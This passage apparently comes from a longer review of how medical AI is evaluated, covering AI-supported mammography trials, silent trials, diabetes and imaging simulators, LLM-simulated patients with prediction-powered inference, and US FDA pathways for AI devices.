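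MASAI, the randomised trial described at the start, also had at least one radiologist read every case. The AI chose whether one or two would read it and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 was just within the 20% margin the investigators had set for non-inferiority. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

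These results show that AI can take over much of the reading without a large rise in interval cancers. They don't test the most radical part of the Swedish replay, in which more than half of the mammograms are not seen by any radiologist.

Spanish researchers have tested something much closer to it, first in a replay and then in a trial. *AI-based Strategies to Reduce Workload in Breast Cancer Screening* (2021) used 15,987 old examinations that included digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image. In the replay, the AI cleared the least suspicious cases and the radiologists' original decisions stood for the rest, except that the AI recalled any woman they had cleared whose examination it rated very suspicious.

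In the later trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), 31,301 women had their mammograms read in two ways. Two radiologists read every case as usual. In parallel, the AI cleared the low-risk cases and two radiologists read the others with its help.

| Change from double reading | Replay, tomosynthesis | Trial, tomosynthesis | Trial, all women |
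| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists' workload | −72.5% | −65.5% | −63.6% |
| Cancers detected | 95 instead of 92 | Stable | +15.2% |
| Women recalled for more tests | −16.7% | Stable | +14.8% |

The replay predicted the saving in work fairly well but was wrong about recalls. It forecast fewer recalls for ordinary two-dimensional mammograms too, where the trial found more. Recalls matter because most recalled women don't have cancer but may spend days or weeks worrying that they do. The trial failed to show that recalls were no worse with AI, although the extra recalls came with more cancers found.

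### Radiologists change how they read

A replay holds clinicians' behaviour fixed. The Spanish replay used decisions that radiologists had made while reading every mammogram without AI. In the trial, the AI first removed the easy cases and marked suspicious areas in the rest. A radiologist who knows that the remaining cases are at higher risk may recall women more readily.

The replay predicted 588 recalls instead of 706, so a change in behaviour that raised recalls by just 20% would have cancelled the whole reduction. The studies can't show whether this happened, because they differed in other ways, including how the AI's opinion could lead to a recall.

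Radiologists can also reject correct advice from AI. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) summarises the AIMS (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening) studies by Google and several British health organisations. In a replay with 115,973 women, the AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers that the original readers had missed. In a second study, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 old cases, for example where the first radiologist and the AI disagreed. The pairs overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended a recall.

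Most of those 93 were interval cancers or cancers found at the next round, which are hard to see, so the 25% is better read as an upper limit on what the AI could add than as a forecast. Even with these mistakes, the complete process was non-inferior to two human readers, and Xi and Golden put the reduction in readings at 46%. The second study is a useful step between a replay and a trial because readers made new decisions about old images. But they knew that nobody would be called back because of those decisions, which might have made them more or less willing to accept the AI's advice.

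A replay is more reliable when radiologists have already seen everything that the alternative system would show them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes such a replay in a British screening service. The AI flagged 1,345 cases that radiologists had cleared, and another review of these cases led to 55 recalls and 11 cancers found. The researchers then calculated that a stricter threshold would have flagged 896 cases, leading to 45 recalls and 10 cancers found. Readers had already judged those 896 cases, so the calculation only had to assume that they would make the same decisions with a shorter list. A looser threshold would be much harder to simulate, because it would include cases that nobody had reviewed again.

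The effect of AI on screening also depends on local rules. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), the ratio of recalls with AI to recalls without it ranged from 0.79 in an American practice to 1.13 in a Spanish programme. The review attributes the variation to the chosen threshold and the way clinics settle disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. It also describes the saving in work as a setting that the operator chooses. In a Danish simulation, AI cut the reading workload by 62.6%, while *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a cut of 33.5% in Denmark's actual programme. The gap can be attributed to the simulation only if both used the same threshold and the same rules for who reads which scans.

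### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the AI runs on current patients' data, but nobody who gives care sees the results. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect care. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, also call it a shadow trial. They regard the lack of local evidence of performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI.

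The AIMS researchers ran one at 12 London screening sites, where the AI read 9,266 new cases. The AI's result was ready a median of 17.7 minutes after the examination, compared with more than two days for the first human reading. But current mammograms differed from the older ones used to set the AI's threshold, a problem called distribution shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that after 3,678 cases the team switched to a threshold that flagged fewer women. If the AI had been in use from the first day, some women might have been called back unnecessarily.

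The replay couldn't have revealed this problem, because it used the older images. The silent trial lasted only about two months at each of the two screening services, which was long enough to compare the AI's results with the cancers found at screening but far too short to count interval cancers. If the AI flags a woman whom both radiologists clear, nobody does a biopsy, and it may take years to find out whether the AI or the radiologists were right.

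Silent trials also vary widely in quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes wide differences in how researchers run them and what they measure, and a lack of clear guidelines. A hospital that has completed a silent trial may have checked accuracy in detail or confirmed little more than that the software runs.

Google's eye screening in Thailand shows which problems a silent trial can and can't detect. The system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and had performed about as well as specialists on archived photographs. In 2020, Beede and colleagues reported that when nurses at 11 Thai clinics used the system, it rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, partly because the rooms weren't dark enough. Slow internet connections held up the queue. Some nurses discouraged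 patients from taking part, since a rejected photograph could mean an unnecessary trip to a distant hospital.

A silent trial would have exposed the rejected photographs and the slow connections, but probably not the nurses' reluctance, because the system's output would not have sent anyone to hospital. The system did better in a later prospective study of more than 7,000 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, reported by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues in 2022. It was about 95% accurate and did about as well as retina specialists.

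### When the AI changes the treatment

Replays work less well for AI that recommends treatment. A mammogram stays the same whoever reads it, but if an algorithm would have given a diabetic patient more insulin than she received, her recorded glucose levels don't show what would have happened at the higher dose.

Researchers can sometimes get around this with off-policy evaluation, which *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends alongside silent trials. In a simple version, they keep only the past patients whose treatment happened to match the AI's recommendation, and give more weight to those whose treatment was unusual:

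estimated average outcome = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ / qᵢ.

Here n is the total number of past patients, the sum covers those whose treatment matched the AI's choice, yᵢ is a patient's outcome, and qᵢ is the probability that clinicians would choose that treatment for such a patient. If clinicians gave a drug to one in five similar patients and the AI would give it to all of them, each patient who received it counts five times.

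The method fails if clinicians never did what the AI recommends, because the records then contain no matching patients to count. It also gives the wrong answer if clinicians chose treatments for reasons that don't appear in the record. For example, if they withheld the drug from patients who looked frail, the treated patients would be healthier than the rest, and the AI's plan to treat everyone would look better than it is.

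### A computer model of diabetes

A mechanistic model can calculate the effect of a treatment that no patient has received. The best-known example in diabetes is the UVA/Padova simulator, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. Developers use it to test dosing algorithms for the "artificial pancreas," which reads a glucose sensor and automatically adjusts an insulin pump.

The simulator has separate equations for the gut, glucose and insulin. A much simpler relative of them shows how it works:

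dG/dt = R/V − X × G − p × (G − G₀).

The left side is how fast blood glucose, G, is changing. Food adds glucose at rate R, and this glucose spreads through a volume V. Insulin removes it at a rate that depends on X, the strength of insulin's effect. The last term pulls glucose back towards a resting level, G₀, at a speed set by p. When the algorithm raises the insulin dose, X rises after a delay and glucose falls. The sensor then sends a new reading, with some error, and the algorithm calculates the next dose.

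Each virtual patient has a different set of values. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026), the original population had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, whose values came from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes. The simulator's predictions agreed with measurements in people. *Diabetes Technology* (2012) reports that the simulator can run a full day of treatment in under two seconds, so developers can test missed meals, double doses and faulty sensors on every virtual patient in minutes.

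In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these dosing algorithms. Developers could then skip a slow stage of testing, but they still had to run studies in people because, as *Diabetes Technology* explains, good performance in the simulator doesn't guarantee good performance in the body. Simulation can test whether an algorithm stays stable in extreme situations and rule out approaches that work badly.

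*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the early versions of the simulator, from 2008 and 2013, ignored the "dawn phenomenon," a rise in glucose early in the morning, and changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. A virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast and dinner had the same glucose curve both times. An algorithm could therefore do well in the simulator and still leave real patients with high glucose every morning. As with the surgical complications missing from Synthea, the morning rise couldn't affect test results until someone added it to the model.

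Researchers added both effects in the 2017 version, after measuring how people absorb and use glucose from meals. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* (2020) describes the change as extending the simulator's valid range from single meals to several meals. A developer who wants to test overnight dosing therefore has to check which version supports it.

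### An imaging trial without patients

VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation) simulated the radiologists as well as the patients. Its researchers asked whether a simulation could have replaced a human trial that compared tomosynthesis with ordinary digital mammography. According to *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (2018), that trial exposed 400 women to radiation from both machines, ran at seven sites over many years, and used 31 radiologists.

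*In silico imaging clinical trials* describes how researchers generated 2,986 virtual breasts with a realistic range of sizes and densities and compressed them as a mammography machine would. They inserted tumours or clusters of calcium deposits into some of the breasts, then simulated the path of X-rays through the tissue to produce images from both types of machine.

A program called a computational reader judged the images. It was given the lesion's exact shape and the location where it would appear if present, and only had to classify each image as containing the lesion or not. This is much easier than a radiologist's task of searching the whole breast for a lesion that could have many shapes.

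The program's task was easier with both machines because it didn't have to search the images. If this raised both scores equally, the difference between them would still be right. But tomosynthesis produces many slices for a radiologist to search, so the simulation could miss a disadvantage of tomosynthesis that would show up in a busy clinic.

VICTRE favoured tomosynthesis, as the human trial had. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (2024) describes the results as a good match. This is a stronger test than most simulated patients have undergone, because it compared the simulation's result on the question under study with that of a human trial. But the researchers were replicating a trial whose result was already known. A correct prediction made before the human trial would have been more convincing.

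The match also concerns how well readers can see lesions, which is only indirectly linked to a woman's health. Researchers are still comparing the two technologies in a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

### Judging whether a model is good enough

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40 (short for "verification and validation"), a standard for deciding how much to trust computer models used to evaluate medical devices. The FDA built on it in guidance from 2023. Both start from the decision the model will inform, since a model can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

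The developer first states the question of interest, such as whether a dosing algorithm is ready for a small study in people. The developer then defines the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering that question and what other evidence there will be. The next step is to assess model risk, because a higher-risk model needs stronger evidence. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

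Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly. For the glucose simulator, a developer could calculate the curve in one-minute steps and again in half-minute steps, and confirm that it hardly changes. Validation compares the results with real-world measurements. A model can pass verification but fail validation, as the 2008 simulator would have at breakfast time even if its equations had been solved accurately.

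The developer also estimates how uncertain the result is by varying the inputs across their plausible ranges, and considers how closely the validation data match the context of use. Data from single meals in a laboratory would only weakly support a claim about a week at home.

The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or physiology and excludes purely data-driven ones, such as LLMs. Applying the same steps to an LLM-simulated patient is still a good way to find out what is missing. Take the simulated man with a blood clot in his lung who blames his asthma:

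| Step | Glucose simulator | LLM-simulated patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question of interest | Is the dosing algorithm ready for a first study in people? | Is the chatbot ready for a first study with supervised patients? |
| Context of use | Takes the place of animal tests; human studies follow | Helps clinicians find questions that the chatbot fails to ask |
| Model risk | A bad algorithm could reach volunteers, whom staff monitor | A missed fault could reach patients, whom staff monitor |
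| Verification | Check that the software solves the equations accurately | Check that replies agree with the case file |
| Validation | Compare glucose curves with those measured in people | Compare the chatbot's results with simulated and real users |
| Uncertainty | Vary insulin sensitivity and other values within measured ranges | Vary memory, vagueness and other traits, mostly without measured ranges |

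The first three steps apply easily to medical chatbots and would improve many studies of them. If a developer instead used the simulated patients to estimate how many emergencies the chatbot would miss in public use, without a later human study, the model risk would be far higher even though the software was the same.

Verification only partly carries over to simulated patients. Software can check a patient's replies against his case file, but no equation determines whether he should mention his long flight, so there is no correct answer to compare with his reply. He can agree with every fact in the file and still not behave like a real patient with a blood clot.

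Simulated users can be validated, but they did poorly when the Oxford study tested them. It is harder to know how far a good result would generalize. Insulin lowers glucose by the same mechanism whichever algorithm orders the dose, so if a glucose model predicts the effects of one algorithm, there is some reason to trust its predictions for another. But a new chatbot may ask different questions in a different tone, and no known law predicts a patient's answers to it from the same patient's answers to the old one. Updating the LLM that plays the patient could also change the simulated answers, even if the case file and instructions stay the same.

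Uncertainty is perhaps the weakest point of LLM-simulated patients. Researchers can measure insulin sensitivity in a few hundred people and give virtual patients the same spread of values. A simulated patient's reluctance might be set to 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, but nobody knows how many real patients are that reluctant. Repeating the conversation mostly shows how random the LLM is. To find out how often people with a blood clot fail to mention a recent flight, researchers have to ask real patients and count.

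## Combining simulated results with a small human study

Researchers who have collected a few hundred real conversations can use them in two ways. They can compare the real conversations with simulated ones and, if the two are similar enough, rely on simulation from then on. Or they can keep the human results in the calculation and use them to correct the simulated ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these strategies for surveys and psychology experiments in which LLMs replace the participants. A developer who tests a medical chatbot on simulated patients faces the same choice.

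### Treating simulated people as interchangeable with real ones

Arguments that simulated and human results are interchangeable usually rest on the two pointing in the same direction, correlating, or being indistinguishable to judges. Hullman and colleagues cite two large comparisons in which simulated and human effects correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, but the simulated effects were too large on average. In one of the two, which repeated 156 psychology and management experiments, LLMs also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

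A correlation doesn't measure whether simulated success rates are too high or too low overall. If simulated users succeed with every chatbot 25 percentage points more often than people do, the correlation across chatbots is perfect, but every simulated success rate is too high.

A low average error can also mislead if the errors differ between the systems being compared. Suppose people succeed 40% of the time with both the old and new versions of a chatbot. The new version asks more questions, which simulated patients always answer but real patients often skip. The simulation estimates success rates of 35% for the old version and 45% for the new. Its average error is zero, yet it shows a 10-point improvement that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an LLM's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence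 intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Running more simulations doesn't correct a bias in the simulated answers. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) calculates that 1,000 simulated responses give a better than 99.9% chance of detecting a small effect, compared with about 52% for 100 human responses. This comparison is fair only if simulated answers match human answers on average. In the example above, a larger simulation would only make the false improvement look more certain.

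According to Hullman and colleagues, simple substitution is safe only if the test cases are absent from the LLM's training data and the LLM's errors do not change the quantity of interest. The first condition is hard to confirm for published vignettes and commercial models. Checking the second requires the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

### The hopeful case

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. Their main evidence is a test on 70 survey experiments with representative US samples. GPT-4's predictions of the average effects had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, after adjustment for measurement error. They describe this as 91% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83%. The correlations for two versions of the older GPT-3 were only −0.09 and 0.25. In another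 study, researchers gave an LLM transcripts of long interviews with 1,052 people. It predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

Anthis and colleagues think researchers can solve the remaining problems, such as answers that are too uniform or too agreeable. One of their suggestions would be easy to try in medicine. A developer could ask an LLM to forecast, as an expert, what share of patients with a blood clot would mention a recent flight, instead of telling it to play a patient.

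Hullman and colleagues reply that good averages can hide large failures. In the 156 repeated experiments, the share of main effects that LLMs reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Laypeople who made the same predictions scored 0.84, which also makes the 0.91 less impressive. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody reported how GPT-4 did on the experiments that people found hard to predict.

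The two groups disagree less about practice than this suggests. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, and Hullman and colleagues accept that use with reservations. They mainly disagree about whether success on one set of studies justifies trusting simulation in the next.

For medical chatbots, the sceptics have the stronger case at present. The 70 experiments measured reactions to a fixed text, whereas a patient's next message depends on the whole conversation. The simulated users in the Oxford study were also poor predictors of real people. Simulation seems least reliable for small effects, and the difference between two versions of a chatbot is often small. Hullman and colleagues describe a set of simulated experiments that got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and both misses were among the smaller ones.

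### Correcting the simulated results

Simulated results can be combined with a small human study even when simulated patients don't behave like real ones. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 simulated conversations, and the simulated patient chooses the right course of action in 61% of them. The developer also recruits 100 people and runs one simulated counterpart for each, with the same case and the same chatbot. The people choose correctly 35% of the time and their counterparts 60%.

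In these pairs, the simulation is 25 points too high. Subtracting 25 points from the result of the large simulation gives

61% + (35% − 60%) = 36%.

In general, with N simulated conversations and n pairs,

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

Here f is 1 if a simulated patient succeeds and 0 otherwise, and Y is defined the same way for a person. The first sum covers the large simulation and the second covers the pairs. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works because the average human result equals the average simulated result plus the average difference between them. A random sample of pairs estimates that difference without bias, however inaccurate the simulator is.

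Doing the same sum in a different order shows what the simulations contribute:

35% + (61% − 60%) = 36%.

The estimate is the human result plus one point, because simulated patients did slightly worse on the 100 paired cases than on the 10,000, which suggests the 100 were slightly harder than average. So the simulations only adjust for luck in the choice of the 100 cases.

### How much the simulations add

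The variance of the corrected estimate is

σ_f² / N + σ_d² / n,

where σ_f² is the variance of the simulated results and σ_d² is the variance of the differences within pairs. With 10,000 simulations the first term almost vanishes, so precision depends on how often people and their counterparts get the same result. The pairs might look like this:

| | Counterpart succeeds | Counterpart fails | Total |
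| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person succeeds | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Person fails | 32 | 33 | 65 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The variance of the differences is then 0.3275, compared with 0.2275 for the human results alone, so the corrected estimate is less precise than the one the developer would get by ignoring the simulations. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), this happens when the variance of the simulated results is more than twice their covariance with the human results.

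*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the simulations a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (mean of the 10,000 − mean of the 100 counterparts).

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulations. The best weight is the covariance divided by σ_f² × (1 + n/N), which here is 0.07 / (0.24 × 1.01) ≈ 0.29.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
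| Simulations alone | 61% | ±1.0 points |
| 100 people alone | 35% | ±9.3 points |
| Simple correction | 36% | ±11.3 points |
| Correction with the best weight | 35.3% | ±8.9 points |

The simulations alone give by far the narrowest margin, around a number that is about 25 points too high.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a simple rule for the gain. With the best weight and many simulations, n people are worth about

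n / (1 − ρ²)

people, where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated results within pairs. If ρ is 0.3, as in the table of pairs, 100 people are worth about 110. They would be worth 196 if ρ were 0.7 and 526 if it were 0.9.

Those higher values may not be achievable. If people succeed 35% of the time and their simulated counterparts 60%, at least 25 of the 100 pairs must disagree. The correlation can then be at most about 0.6, which makes 100 people with simulated counterparts worth at most about 156 people without them. Running each counterpart several times and using the share of successes would remove this limit in principle, but in the Oxford study, repeated runs of a scenario nearly always gave the same result.

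Differences between people also limit how much a simulator can help. Suppose the true success rate is 20% for half the cases and 50% for the other half. Even a simulator that gave the exact rate for every case would have a correlation of only 0.31 with individual results, because some people succeed and others fail on the same case. Adding its results to a study of 100 people would make the study as precise as one with 111 people. To do much better, a simulator would have to predict both which cases are hard and which people will succeed.

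The few published gains are similarly small. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human subjects as the gold standard and LLM predictions as extra information. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective size of the human sample to at most 11,275. Another group gained up to 14% on two social surveys. The Oxford slope of 0.33 for GPT-4o implies a correlation of roughly 0.3, so the gain would have been about 10% for choosing a course of action and close to zero for naming conditions.

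Weighting can't guarantee an improvement in a small study, because researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same few people. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 with 100 people and 0.24 with 20. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) adds that using more predictions can make the estimate worse when their quality varies.

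Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate the correction might be just as happy with the human data alone. In the worked example they probably would be, because ten more participants in the Oxford study would have cost £22.50 in payments. The correction is more attractive when each human conversation is expensive, for example because a physician has to watch it.

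### What the correction assumes

The human cases must be a random sample from the population the developer cares about. Song and colleagues warn that researchers usually can't tell from the data whether this is true, so the study's design has to ensure it. In the shopping tasks that Seshadri and colleagues tested, the simulation was about right on average for speakers of Standard American English but gave an overestimate of about 11 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A correction based only on the first group would have been close to zero and left that overestimate in place. Researchers can correct for having too few people from a group by reweighting the sample, but only if it includes some.

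Each counterpart should also get the same case as the person and a profile that the developer could produce for the other 10,000. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated users on maths tutoring and document writing. GPT-4o wrote many of their profiles from the same real conversations that were then used to check the simulator. This is a reasonable way to find out whether detailed profiles help, but it would bias a correction. Suppose counterparts built from transcripts succeed 45% of the time, while the 10,000 with invented profiles still succeed 61% of the time. The corrected estimate would be 61% + (35% − 45%) = 51%, although people succeed only about 35% of the time.

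Real and simulated patients have to use the same version of the chatbot. Measuring the 25-point gap once and subtracting it from the simulated score of every later version is unreliable, because the gap can change. If a later version asks twice as many questions, for example, real patients may give up while simulated ones carry on, and the gap will grow.

The human study must also measure the outcome in question. If it records only what people say they would do, the corrected estimate describes only that. A study that ends with the conversation can't correct a simulated estimate of six-month survival, because it has no human survival data to compare it with.

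The formula can make an estimate look more precise than it is, especially for rare harms. Suppose 30 of the 10,000 simulated conversations end in serious harm, but none of the 100 pairs does, for either the person or the counterpart. The correction and the estimated variance of the differences are then both zero, so the formula gives a harm rate of 0.3%, plus or minus 0.1 percentage points. Yet by the rule of three, zero harms among 100 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

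Finally, developers should not tune the simulator on the same pairs they use to correct it. If they adjust its instructions until the counterparts match those 100 people, the correction will be zero. The simulator may still be 10 points too high on new cases, and developers could not detect this from the data. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. One remedy is to divide the pairs into five groups, tune the simulator on four, calculate the differences on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been held out once.

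### A study that would test a simulator

A correction applies to only one chatbot. Developers would gain much more from a simulator that correctly ranked several chatbots by how well people do with them, even if its scores were all too high. Testing the ranking requires several chatbots, because a simulator that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 6 chance of ordering three correctly, the number in the Oxford study. The chance falls to 1 in 24 with four chatbots and 1 in 720 with six.

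The chatbots tested should include some of similar quality. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between people and nine AI assistants. When the simulated users were given detailed profiles, the rank correlations between simulated and human ratings were 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing. But these figures were calculated over 27 groups, which split each assistant's results by the difficulty of the maths problem or the type of document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from every assistant doing worse on hard problems. In the writing task, people also rated all but two weak assistants similarly, so a simulator could score well just by spotting those two.

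A medical version could randomly assign people to six chatbots. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 35% and 45%, it would need about 373 conversations per chatbot, or 2,238 in total. If everyone worked through two cases, that would take about 1,120 people, fewer than the Oxford study recruited. The study would need more people if many of them shared the same few cases, because their results would not be independent.

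Before each conversation, participants would fill in a short questionnaire about their age, health knowledge and experience with chatbots. Each participant's simulated counterpart would receive those answers and the same case, but nothing from the participant's conversation. The same scoring rule would apply to both conversations.

The researchers would fix the simulator's model, instructions and stopping rule, then run it and publish its predictions before recruiting anyone. The predictions should cover each chatbot's success rate and the ranking of all six. Anthis and colleagues call for such registration, ideally alongside forecasts from human experts. A medical study should also register how well each chatbot scores on its own when given the full case, because the simulated patients add nothing if those scores predict the human ranking just as well.

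The main test would use the pairs of chatbots for which human results clearly differ and count how often the simulator predicted the better one. The researchers could also use the simulations to make the human comparison between any two chatbots more precise. If both chatbots handle every case, the formula of Chen, Guo and Li applies with differences in place of single results, so the gain in precision depends on how well simulated differences predict human ones. A simulator may predict these differences much better or worse than it predicts each chatbot's results. If the researchers decide which chatbots need more human testing as results come in, they need methods designed for that, such as those in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

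A second group of people would show how well one human sample predicts another, which is the fairest standard for a simulator. Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people do the same tasks in their customer-service study. GPT-4o, the best simulator in their main table on this measure, predicted success rates almost as well as another group of people did, with an average error of 9.6 points compared with 8.1, even though its communication style was among the least human. But everyone used the same agent, so the study couldn't test whether simulators rank agents correctly.

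A simulator that passed the test could help a developer choose which version of a chatbot to take into a human study. Passing would not show that the simulator's ranking holds for later chatbots, but researchers could begin to check this by adding a newly released one to the test each year.

### What medical researchers have done so far

No published medical study appears to have used this design or corrected simulated conversations using human ones. Bean and colleagues came closest in the Oxford study, which included a preregistered comparison of people and simulated users. But they did not combine the two sets of results, and three chatbots were too few to test a ranking.

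Other medical studies use small human samples for different purposes. For *DischargeBench*, two emergency physicians talked with 48 simulated patients and rated traits such as health literacy and recall to test how realistic the simulations were. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) used 93 physician-scored answers to improve an LLM that grades clinical reasoning. That makes the LLM grade more like a physician but doesn't show how patients would respond.

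Researchers have applied prediction-powered inference to medicine, mostly with predictions about real patients. Chen, Guo and Li apply it to blood pressure measurements and skin images, among other examples. *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials* (Poulet, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses models of disease progression to predict how each trial participant would do without treatment, which reduces the number of participants a trial needs. *How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients* (Tran, Poulet and colleagues, 2026) takes up the approach for SCA2, a rare inherited disease that affects coordination, where recruiting enough patients is especially hard.

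LLMs can supply such predictions too. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports that, in one setting, they improved precision about as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would. The trial keeps its random assignment and its real outcomes, so a poor prediction makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. With a gain that large, a trial of AI Consult could detect a modest benefit with about 24,000 patients instead of about 36,000. The real reduction would probably be much smaller, because it is hard to predict which 2% of patients will have a bad outcome.

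## What regulators and reporting standards accept

Companies can often sell medical AI without running a trial, or even a small human study like the one just described. The evidence they must provide first varies by country and depends as much on what they claim the product is for as on what the software does.

### Approval by similarity to an older device

In the United States, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a medical device unless an exemption applies. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) describes three main routes to market. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The 510(k) route requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent"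 to a device already legally on sale.

The FDA's list of AI devices included 1,614 authorisations by the end of June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The list counts new versions separately, and Alshahrani estimates that it covers 1,195 different devices.

Suppose one company gets De Novo authorisation for software that flags possible bleeds on brain scans. A second company can then get 510(k) clearance by showing that its program has the same purpose, is about as accurate on stored scans, and raises no new kind of safety question. A third company can compare its program with the second company's. None of them has to show that patients recover more often when a hospital uses the software. Such chains are common. Of the 40 De Novo devices, 22 opened categories in which FDA later granted 181 clearances through 510(k).

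FDA can still ask for trials through the special requirements it sets for some categories of device. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the existing rules for digital therapies without AI call for well-controlled clinical trials. A company with a chatbot that treats depression might therefore need a trial even if it could cite an older device as a precedent.

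### Software that FDA does not review

A 2016 law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria the software must meet. It can't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It has to work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines. It has to support a professional's decision without directing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

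FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a legal analysis of the 6 January version, describes a considerable loosening since 2022. FDA previously treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. It now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies.

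It is still hard to tell which programs FDA would regulate. FDA would not regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted trouble within 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody knows where the cutoff lies between these two cases. They also warn that risk scores could endanger patients if companies haven't properly validated them.

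Applied to the kinds of system discussed earlier, the American rules would probably work out like this:

| System | Probable status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that reads mammograms | Device | It analyses images |
| AI that warns doctors about an electrocardiogram | Device | It analyses a signal |
| A tool like AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's notes | Possibly exempt | It advises a professional, who may be able to check its reasons |
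| A chatbot sold to tell patients how urgently they need care | Device | It advises patients |
| An app that tracks sleep and encourages relaxation | Exempt, or FDA doesn't enforce the rules | It makes no claim to treat a disease |

The exemption for tools like AI Consult assumes that professionals who can check a recommendation will rely on their own judgement. That is doubtful, since neither the physicians in Madrid nor the health workers in Kano were good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. FDA recommends that companies describe their validation studies to users, but it doesn't review exempt software before sale.

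Wellness products have a separate exemption, which depends heavily on how a company words its claims. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a company may claim that tracking sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". If it claims that the product helps treat an anxiety disorder, the exemption no longer applies. FDA adds that being covered by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

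General-purpose chatbots usually avoid regulatory review because their makers don't present them as medical devices. For example, OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. People can still ask it whether to go to hospital, so the triage errors described earlier matter whatever its legal status.

FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). FDA's decision-support guidance from later that month still lists the international document with the same name as the withdrawn guidance among the policies the agency intends to follow.

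### Europe and Britain

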